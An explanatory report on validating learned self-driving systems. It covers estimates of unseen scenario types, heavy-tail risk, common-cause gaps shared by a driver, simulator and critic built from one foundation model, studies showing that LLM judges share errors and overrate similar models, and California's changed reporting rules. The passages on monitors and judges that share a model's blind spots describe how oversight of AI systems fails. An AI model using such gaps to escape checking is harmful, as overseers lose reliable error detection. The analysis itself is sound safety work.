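The chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about n₁/N, where N is the number of encounters so far and n₁ is the number of types seen once. If a log of a million encounters contains 200 such types, the chance is about 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. This is because an encounter picked at random from the log has a 200 in a million chance of being the only example of its type, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

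*Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* sets out the general formula, which leads to the same result. Each type seen r times gets an adjusted count of (r + 1)·n_(r+1)/n_r. For r = 0, each unseen type gets n₁/n₀, so all n₀ of them together get n₁. Dividing by N gives their share of future encounters, n₁/N, which can be calculated without knowing n₀.

At that rate, a fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 200 encounters with new types the next day. Most would probably be harmless, since a type can be new without being difficult. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that the estimator's bias falls in proportion to 1/N, so bias is a minor concern in a log of this size.

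A bigger problem is how to define a type. The share of encounters that count as new depends on how finely types are defined, from almost none if every cut-in is the same type to almost all if the colour of the car matters. The log also has to resemble future driving, so a million encounters in Phoenix can't be used to estimate the chance of meeting a new type in a city with trams.

A company that recalculates the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks good enough may stop on a day when it looks good only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of new types of failure that remains valid however often a developer checks it. Such a bound is closer to what a safety case needs than an estimate for new types of scene.

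Researchers tested a method for putting an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure. They used recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A robotaxi company would need a limit far lower than 10%. Even in the simplest calculation, a limit of one in a million requires about three million independent encounters without a new type of failure.

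### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman doubts that a company can make a car safe enough by finding and fixing surprises one by one. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cases. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles.

| | Few types of surprise | Many types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
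| Average miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types found in testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those found | Far more than before | 1.01 million |

The second case has a heavy tail, meaning it has so many rare events that their combined risk stays high. A billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% better. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that a company might be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all its evidence about the known ones is good.

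Koopman's numbers are illustrative, but a company could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which case is closer to its own. In the first case, almost no surprises would appear exactly once. In the second, about 990 would, so the estimate would correctly predict roughly one new surprise every million miles.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reply that repeated searches and more than ten years of road testing make the company's scenario database converge on a representative set for a given ODD. They favour covering a broad range of scenarios over testing every variation. This is reasonable if surprises have a lot in common. For example, a car can brake for a mattress, a ladder or a barbecue grill. Koopman accepts part of this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

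Waymo's review of its test set, described earlier, partly supports each side. The set lacked about a quarter of the collisions reviewed, but nearly half of the missing ones were of one kind, so one new group of tests could fill much of the gap. The rate at which new scenarios still appear would be better evidence of convergence. Waymo's release criteria include this rate for high-severity scenarios, but the published criteria contain no figures.

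Companies also rely on remote staff to help robotaxis in situations the cars can't handle. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman regards this as an admission that the industry cannot train for every rare event. He thinks remote help can work, provided the car detects when it needs help. Learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a safety case that relies on remote help needs evidence of how often the car fails to request help when it needs it.

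### Coverage for a distilled driver

People divide traffic into categories such as cyclists, junctions and rain, but a neural network's failures may not match those categories. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case can be a driving situation or merely an unusual combination of pixels, and that some rare cases are easy. Koopman's team found that an early perception system struggled to detect people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A test suite with thousands of pedestrians could cover every category and still miss this problem.

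Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly ordinary things, such as school buses. With distillation, a scene may be common in the teacher model's training data but rare in the student's, so a company needs to count how often each scene appears in both sets.

Testers can avoid human categories by measuring coverage in a model's feature space, the kind of numerical representation that Zoox used to cluster driving clips. But Farid and colleagues built their model on the perception system's output, such as each object's position, speed and class, rather than on camera images. Its features would not distinguish a pedestrian in a yellow coat from one in a grey coat, and would leave out any pedestrian the perception system missed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for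 Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes more generally that clusters can be only as complete as the features behind them.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation from situations with no examples to situations with too few. A developer sets a minimum number of examples and estimates how much of future use will involve situations with fewer. For a distilled driver, it would make sense to calculate this in the student's feature space, because the student may have lost distinctions that its teacher makes. But if the student represents smoke and fog almost identically, tests with plenty of fog will make smoke look well covered even if they include little of it. Comparing the student's clusters with the teacher's could reveal such cases, though apparently no one has published a test of this on a driving model.

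In automated failure search, software repeatedly changes a scene, keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a crash, until the car fails. This method doesn't need categories. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, uses an AI tool called BreakPoint to look for such failures and feeds the results into its risk model. The study of model-aware scene generation described earlier suggests that the search should run on the student itself.

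A search can also spend effort on failures that hardly ever happen. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these might improve safety less than fixing one fault that appears every week. The company therefore needs to estimate how often cars would encounter each failure it finds. A search that finds no failures shows only that this search method found none within its budget.

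Replacing the student also invalidates some of the earlier testing. The list of scene types remains useful as long as the ODD stays the same, because it describes the road, but a list of failure types applies only to the version of the student that was tested. The bound from Li and colleagues holds only if the chance of a new failure never rises during testing. A new student could fail in ways the old one did not, so the count has to start again.

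Automatic grading would make that less expensive. In the coding experiment, Li and colleagues combined an imperfect AI grader with human checks and needed 896 human labels instead of 3,045, although the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Their guarantee requires every real failure to have some chance of a human check. A company whose staff review only the events its critic flags does not meet this condition, because they will never see a failure the critic always misses.

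## When the driver, its tests and its grader share one parent model

A critic with a gap in its training will keep missing the same kind of failure, whereas a critic that misses a failure by chance will probably catch the next one like it. If the driver has the same gap, it will cause the failures that the critic cannot find. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

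At Waymo, the driver, simulator and critic all come from one foundation model. Waymo presents this as an advantage, and it is one when the foundation model improves, because all three can benefit. But a gap in the foundation model can also spread to all three.

Other companies face versions of the problem. Wayve's GAIA-2 simulator can take embeddings from a driving model as input. NVIDIA markets Alpamayo as both teacher and critic, and promotes its driving models, simulator and datasets together as a "self-reinforcing development loop". If several carmakers distil from the same teacher, their cars could also share a fault.

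### A cable across the road

In a hypothetical case, a storm leaves a power cable hanging across a street at windscreen height. Hanging cables are so rare in the foundation model's training data that its embeddings of the street are almost the same with or without the cable. The student model that drives the car inherits this weakness and plans a path through the cable.

Engineers who think of fallen cables might ask the simulator for a scene with one. It could generate a convincing storm scene, with leaves on the road and a leaning pole, but omit the cable or give it no lidar reflections. The simulated car would then drive through without a collision and pass the test.

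Later, a car in the fleet scrapes under a real cable. The critic processes the log as smooth driving in a clear lane and flags nothing. Waymo's outer loop starts with a flag from the critic, so the event produces no new training data. The safety case now contains a passed test and a log with no flags, which seem to confirm each other but both result from the same gap in the parent model.

Reinforcement learning could make the fault harder to remove. Waymo uses the simulator and the critic to run the driver's inner loop. If neither penalises driving into a cable, and slowing down reduces the driver's reward for progress, training will reinforce the mistake.

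A flaw inherited from the parent model may still be caught. Waymo adapts the foundation model separately to each role, so the critic may learn a distinction that the driver lacks. The critic can also use the part of the log recorded after the car acted, which the driver did not have. If the car hit the cable, a cracked windscreen would alert staff even if no model had recognised it, but a near miss would leave no such damage.

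### What shared errors cost

Suppose a driver errs in 1 in 10,000 hazards and a checker misses 1 in 100 of the same hazards. If their errors are independent, both fail in 1 in a million hazards.

Now suppose that 10% of the driver's errors come from a gap that the checker shares, so the checker misses all of those. It still misses 1 in 100 of the rest:

Joint failure rate = d·[s + (1 − s)·m]

Here d is the driver's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the checker is bound to miss, and m is the checker's miss rate on the rest. The result is 0.0001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 10.9 failures per million hazards, about eleven times the rate if the two systems' errors were independent.

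| Share of driver errors that the checker is bound to miss | Joint failures per million hazards, checker misses 1 in 100 | Joint failures per million hazards, checker misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 51 | 50 |

Making the checker ten times better cuts joint failures by 90% if no errors are shared, but by only about 7% if 10% of errors are shared. In the second case, the company would gain far more by removing the shared errors.

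Testing the checker alone would not reveal the problem, because it already misses about 1,000 of every 100,000 hazards and the shared gap adds only one more. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always coincide. When errors are this rare, even a correlation that small can invalidate the calculation.

Some risk models account for dependence between failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) sets a separate failure rate for the car's decisions when its perception has already failed on the same hazard. In some of its experiments that rate is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million when perception works. These rates are assumptions, and a company would have to replace them with measurements from its own system.

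### Waymo's onboard validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo described its onboard validation layer as an "independent", AI-based safety system. The layer checks every path the driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic law, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

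In December 2025, Waymo listed "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of its foundation model's world decoder. It also said the model's explicit representations of objects and road layouts make safety checks possible while the car is driving.

The two accounts are compatible because a separate program can check a path while relying on the foundation model for its description of the scene. It would reject a turn too sharp for the car's speed, or a path through a red light that the encoder had detected. It would approve the path through the cable because the description doesn't include the cable.

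Waymo has not made clear whether the layer interprets raw sensor data itself, or whether its AI components come from the foundation model or share its training data. It is also unclear what the car does after the layer rejects a path, or how often that happens. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell which faults in the driver the layer would catch. The two halves of the onboard computer protect against broken hardware but not against faults in the model, because two copies of the same model make the same mistake.

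Some access to the driving model could help a checker, because the planner's internal representations may contain signs of trouble that its chosen path does not reveal. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these representations can predict failures, but that the car's observable state and planned path also carry useful information. It examines whether internal access helps a monitor that already has this information. If the gain is small for a particular car, its developer loses little by building a checker that doesn't depend on the planner's internals.

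### Checkers at other companies

Zoox (2026) describes its equivalent more specifically, as an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe or whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) counted this among the unusual features of Zoox's safety case.

A second perception system could detect an object that the first one missed. Zoox does not specify whether the two share sensors, training logs or labels, any of which could cause both to miss the same object. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the published framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

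NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV system uses an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" of conventional software for redundancy and guardrails. The first car with the system is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it provides only Level 2 driver assistance, so the car's safety record will reflect its human drivers as well as the safety stack.

Mobileye uses two perception subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with lidar and radar. It multiplies their chances of missing a critical object to get the chance that both miss it, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Independence is more plausible with different sensors than with two networks reading the same images. But a thin cable is hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, so the product would underestimate the chance that both subsystems miss it.

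The Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) has a more careful version, which allows the joint failure rate to be up to c times the product of the separate rates. In the earlier example, with 10% of errors shared, c would have to be about 11. The definition makes the assumption explicit, but the developer still has to find out how large c is.

The same paper sets out Mobileye's rules for keeping a safe distance. Under its example parameters, a car should not enter the path of a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h if the pedestrian is less than roughly 15 metres away. Gaps in a training set can't change this calculation, but the rule still needs a perception system to detect the pedestrian, or at least to recognise that something could be hiding one.

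*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested a separate safety layer in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driver but not from the safety layer. The driver alone crashed in every run, while the versions with a safety layer braked and never crashed. This shows the benefit of an independent layer, but the experiment ensured that the layer did not share the driver's fault. A company still has to establish that its own layer is independent.

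### The HySAFE-AI analysis

In *HySAFE-AI*, NVIDIA researchers Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) adapted two established engineering methods to such systems. They analysed a reference design for end-to-end driving that combines parts of Wayve's GAIA-2 with GenAD, another generative driving model.

The first method, failure modes and effects analysis, lists what can go wrong and scores each item from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. One item is a phantom pedestrian on a highway, caused by storing the model's internal values at too low a precision. It scored 9, 7 and 4, for a risk priority number of 252.

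The researchers then added safeguards. A policy monitor estimates how uncertain the driving model is and whether a scene is unlike its training data. A safety evaluator applies rules and physics to each path, and an arbitrator selects a path that has passed both checks. With a monitor designed for coarse storage, the detection score for the phantom pedestrian fell from 4 to 1, and its risk number fell to 63. The risk number also fell from 252 to 63 for mispredicted movement of other road users, and from 150 to 50 for physically impossible manoeuvres.

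All these numbers come from expert judgement. For each of the eight failure modes, the researchers lowered only the detection score, always to 1, the best possible value. The analysis is a useful guide to where a safeguard belongs, but it does not measure how well the safeguard works.

The second method, fault tree analysis, traces how failures combine to cause an accident. In the original design, some single failures could cause one. With the safeguards, an accident requires at least two failures, which Pitale and colleagues present as the main structural gain. The size of this gain depends on the same assumption as before. If an unfamiliar object leaves the driving model confidently wrong, a monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty may fail for the same reason, and the two failures in the tree would then amount to one. Pitale and colleagues also warn that the computing time the safeguards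 need could slow the car's response.

### Programs written separately still failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Their reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested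 reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, and in two of those cases eight did. That is about ten times the roughly 126 joint failures that would be expected from the programs' individual failure rates if they failed independently.

The causes were ordinary human mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Programs from both universities shared faults, even though the teams were separate. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unique faults more easily than common ones.

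The experiment provoked a dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some supporters of multi-version software of misstating their work. They had tested only one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that calculations assuming versions fail independently can overstate reliability, not that multiple versions were useless.

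The 27 programs had no common parent, so for driving models the experiment is evidence about the effect of task difficulty more than of shared ancestry. Two companies could train separate models on data from separate fleets, and both models could still fail on hanging cables because such cables are rare and thin everywhere.

### Language models as judges

More recent evidence comes from language models, which developers often use to grade one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

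Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's company. A critic that grades a driver with the same gap is in a similar position.

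Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that across nine AI judges, a model's similarity to the judge raised its grade even after they controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against the answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

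Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike. A critic built from a different parent model might therefore improve a driver's training as well as its testing, but nobody appears to have tested this with driving models.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

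Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Five small open models, each prompted in two different ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

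Some of those shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which every good judge would contradict. Hossain and colleagues do not identify why the judges share mistakes, and their results on common ancestry are mixed. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random starting point of training, had more correlated errors than different models had on average. But judges from the same family were more alike than others on one dataset and less alike on another.

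Combining the leading models with the small ones gave much more independent evidence, because the two groups' errors were almost unrelated. But the combined group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. For a safety case, a weaker critic with different blind spots could still help find cases that the main critic misses.

Using a different type of grader does not guarantee independent judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that the two types made many of the same errors. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which included shared training and overly literal reading.

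None of these rates applies directly to a car. The judges graded text, often without an objective outcome to check against, whereas sensors and repair bills can confirm a collision. But the studies do show that being highly accurate or coming from separate companies is poor evidence that two models' errors are independent. A driver and critic derived from the same model start with more in common than most of the language models in these experiments, and no company appears to have published the correlation between their errors.

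### Waymo's reply and how to test it

Waymo argues that the critic is the safeguard, because without a strong one the driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate grader is better than none. Waymo trains its critic for a different task from the driver's, and says that the foundation model's explicit outputs give the critic "strong verifiable feedback signals". A measured distance to a cyclist is harder to get wrong than an overall impression of good driving, but only if the encoder detected the cyclist.

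Waymo also relies on evidence from outside the model. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week without a human driver, riders and communities report problems, and experts review the results before a release. A car can encounter the cable on a real street even if the simulator can't generate one. But if the critic selects which events people review, they won't review the ones it misses. Rider reports, damaged cars and police records don't depend on the critic's selection.

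A company could test for shared gaps directly by stringing a real cable across a closed track, driving the car towards it at low speed with a safety driver, and recording the sensor data. The same recording could be used to test the driver, the validation layer and the critic without the simulator. Engineers could then simulate the same scene and compare the simulated sensor data with the recording. Ideas for such tests should come from sources other than the foundation model, such as insurance claims or electricity companies' records.

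Engineers could also delete an object from the encoder's output, as the CARLA experiment did, and see which safeguards still react. If the validation layer misses every deleted object, it depends on the encoder, and the safety case should not credit it with catching the encoder's mistakes. Staff can also review a random sample of the drives that the critic did not flag. If a sample of 3,000 contained no serious errors, it would show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged drives. A review of this size would reveal common errors that the critic misses, but not rare ones.

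The most direct measurement is how often the checker misses the driver's errors. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, a company needs about 300 independent driver errors, and the checker must catch them all. If the driver makes one error in every 10,000 hazards, collecting 300 errors takes three million hazards. If the company's cars met one hazard every 1,000 miles, they would have to drive three billion miles, about 15 times the driverless distance Waymo had reported by August 2026.

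Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for aerospace software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, at very low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

Simulation can supply driver errors faster, but only of the types that the simulator can generate. The company's other option is to claim in the safety case that the checker catches 90% of the driver's errors instead of 99%. To support that claim, the checker would need to catch 29 errors without a miss. On the same assumptions, that would take 290 million miles, which a large fleet can drive, but the company would have to accept a joint failure rate of up to ten per million hazards.

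## Road tests and the end of California's disengagement reports

A human safety driver doesn't share the foundation model's gaps, so they have a fair chance of seeing the hanging cable and braking even if the driving software, the validation layer and the critic all miss it. Each switch from automated to human driving during a test is called a disengagement, whether the system or the safety driver starts it. For more than a decade, companies testing in California had to report how often this happened.

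### What companies reported

From 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report every year how many miles their cars had driven in automated mode. They also had to report when and where each disengagement happened, meaning that a safety driver had taken over because of a technical failure or another concern. Anyone could divide the miles by the number of disengagements to rank the companies. In 2020, Claims Journal described the figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

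The last disengagement reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, published three companies' disengagement rates in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

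| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went about three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If disengagements are independent, the 95% ranges are roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. But that doesn't mean Zoox's software is three times better, and the DMV warns that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

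Consumer Watchdog compared the disengagement figures anyway, arguing that Nuro was not ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. Nuro's distance between disengagements had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. Worse software could explain the fall, but so could harder routes, a new vehicle or more cautious safety drivers.

### How the safer programme can look worse

Companies usually tell safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, but Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* pointed out early on that what counts as doubt varies between drivers and between companies. Companies also differed in which disengagements they reported. Cruise, then one of the largest robotaxi developers, announced one disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020, according to The Robot Report, but this counted only the disengagements Cruise considered "reportable".

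Suppose two companies each drive a million test miles on similar roads. Company A tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and Company B tells them to wait until they are sure they need to.

| In one million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that would cause a crash if nobody took over | 10 | 30 |
| Takeovers | 200 | 50 |
| Crashes prevented by takeovers | 10 | 27 |
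| Crashes that still happen | 0 | 3 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Company A's software makes a third as many dangerous errors as Company B's, and its cars never crash, yet its reported disengagement rate is four times worse. Company B could improve its rate further by telling its drivers to wait even longer before taking over, which would probably cause more crashes.

The choice of roads can have as large an effect. Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 5,000 miles on city streets and one every 50,000 on motorways. With the same software, it would average about 26,000 miles per disengagement if 90% of its test miles were on motorways, but about 5,500 if 90% were in the city.

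The reports also left out a growing share of the driving, because the DMV did not require disengagement reports for commercial service under a deployment permit. When a company began commercial service with its best-tested software on its best-tested streets, that driving no longer counted toward its average disengagement rate. New areas and less mature software then made up more of the driving it still reported.

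This probably helps explain Waymo's slow progress by this measure. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) reported that Waymo's distance between disengagements had just risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. Seven years later it was only about 75% higher, although Waymo's driverless fleet was by then covering millions of miles a week.

The reports also excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any system below Level 3. Tesla, which sells driver assistance to the public, has logged no automated test miles in California since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. It therefore had no disengagement rate to compare.

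### What replaced the reports

The DMV first planned to ask for more disengagement data. Its 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly, a change that San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed. A state bill that year, LegiScan's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to cars in commercial service.

Companies objected, and in December 2025 the DMV proposed dropping the measure. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, especially with a safety driver in the car. It agreed with the companies that other measures were more directly connected to safety.

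| New measure | What companies must report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly for tests with a safety driver, quarterly for Level 3 cars in service |
| Immobilisations | Stops in an active traffic lane where a driverless car cannot continue without human help | Monthly for driverless tests, quarterly for cars in service |
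| Hard braking | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly for all tests |

Companies also report mileage, collisions and any police notices of traffic violations. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

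Immobilisation reports partly fill the gap left by disengagement reports because they include robotaxis in commercial service, but they measure only one kind of failure. They count a car that stops in a traffic lane because it cannot interpret a fallen cable, but not one that drives into the cable without stopping.

Hard braking is also ambiguous, since the car may have responded well to a child running into the road or approached a crossing too fast. The companies must therefore report what the car braked for, how far away it was and how quickly the gap was closing. Waymo asked the DMV to raise the threshold to 8 m/s² and make other changes, which it said could together remove more than 98% of the reports. The DMV refused because this would exclude many conflicts relevant to safety.

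The rule's 35 mph threshold is harder to defend. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. But SFMTA (2025) objected that San Francisco has almost no such roads except freeways, so driving in the city would probably produce no braking reports. Pedestrians can die when cars hit them at lower speeds, and the agency asked the DMV to include at least all hard braking that involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. The final rule kept the threshold and did not add that exception.

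### The case for keeping disengagements

One alternative was to improve the reports instead of abolishing them. In an earlier rulemaking on testing without a driver, the AAA motoring clubs asked for clearer instructions so that companies would report disengagements more specifically and consistently, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A common form could have separated routine takeovers from urgent ones and city miles from motorway miles.

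The new measure also depends on judgement. SFMTA did not necessarily oppose the change, but it called the definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, complained that the term was vague and might bring back disengagement reporting under another name. Nuro wanted to report only unexpected failures.

The DMV replied that the new category focuses on safety-critical events rather than drivers' subjective decisions. It rejected Nuro's proposal because each company would distinguish expected from unexpected failures differently, and some foreseeable failures are still dangerous. Companies must choose a cause from set categories, such as software, hardware or weather, and describe it in plain language.

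This reply leaves a problem for learned drivers, because a neural network can cause harm while every component works as designed, as discussed earlier in connection with ISO 21448. Suppose a student model plans a smooth path through a hanging cable and the safety driver brakes. This was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, but the new one requires the company to decide whether the student's mistake was a "malfunction or degradation". A cautious company would report it as a software issue, but another could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The agency should state that a dangerous planning or perception error counts, even if the software was running normally.

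The public may also lose access to data. Cities asked the DMV to publish the new reports or at least share them with local authorities. The agency declined to commit to releasing the raw reports, citing trade secrets and personal data. The old figures were misleading, but outsiders could see them and explain why. Even if the new reports are a better measure, they will be less useful to researchers if only the DMV and the company that filed them can examine them.

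Waymo proposed a different replacement, in which experienced companies would compare their rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes with those of human drivers. The DMV called the idea compelling but rejected it because small fleets have too few crashes for a reliable comparison and because it wanted near-real-time oversight. When Kodiak proposed relying mainly on crash reports, the agency replied that these arrive only after the harm has happened and leave out near misses. The same reasoning supports collecting good data on takeovers.

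### Testing a new student with a safety driver

Disengagements are more useful for comparing versions of one company's software than for comparing companies. If the same safety drivers test the old and new student models on the same streets under the same instructions, many of the distortions affect both results equally. It helps if the drivers don't know which version is in the car, since they may watch a new one more nervously.

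Before the new student controls a car, the company can run it in the background, a method called shadow running. The student receives live sensor data and plans a path, but a human or the current release drives the car. Engineers look for moments when the student would have acted differently. If the student runs on the car's computer, engineers can also check whether it responds in time, although the computer needs enough spare capacity to run both models.

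If the old and new students come from the same teacher, both may plan to drive through the cable, so comparing them would show no disagreement. Comparing the new student with a human driver who swerves around the cable would expose the mistake.

Shadow running is good for finding disagreements but, like the open-loop tests described earlier, poor at showing how they would have ended.

In a staged rollout, the company next lets the student drive under supervision, then releases it to a few driverless cars, and expands only if the results stay good. Suppose the old student needed an urgent takeover every 10,000 miles. In 100,000 supervised miles, an equally good new student would need about ten takeovers. The company could decide in advance to stop if the new student needs 16 or more. An equally good student would reach that number only about 5% of the time, while one that needs takeovers twice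 as often would reach it about 84% of the time. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would finish the test in ten days.

The same test for errors that happen once in a million miles would need 10 million miles, or nearly three years with those cars. Supervised testing can therefore catch a student that has become clearly worse at common tasks, but not one that has lost a rare skill. California requires at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company can apply to test ordinary cars without one. If the cars made no serious errors over that distance, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than about once every 17,000 miles.

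Companies can learn more from each takeover by running the "what if" simulations described earlier. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, was already doing this when Robohub covered the early disengagement reports. In the example of the two companies, a perfect simulator would show 10 crashes among company A's 200 takeovers and 27 among company B's 50, which would correctly indicate that A's software is safer.

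A real simulator makes mistakes, which matter most for the cautious company. If it wrongly predicted a crash in 5% of company A's 190 harmless takeovers, it would add about ten false crashes to the ten real ones. It could also miss a real crash if it left out the cable, or if it assumed that the car behind would brake when its driver was looking at a phone. Company A can check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded drive up to the takeover, but has no recording of what would have happened without the takeover.

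That missing outcome limits every supervised test. A safety driver who brakes early may have prevented a death or interrupted a car that was about to stop safely, and the log looks the same in both cases. Better instructions and more accurate simulators can reduce the uncertainty, but the company can observe how the software handles a situation alone only if the safety driver doesn't intervene, and the driver's job is to intervene in the most dangerous cases.

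## What crash data show

In a supervised test, a safety driver may brake before a mistake causes a crash, so no one learns what would have happened. A driverless car has no safety driver, so its crash record comes closer than any supervised test to showing how the software drives alone, although remote staff can still help it. Comparing that record with human driving is harder because many human crashes are never reported to police and the car's software may have changed since the record was collected.

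Waymo has published the largest record of driverless travel. According to its Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. About 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
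| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

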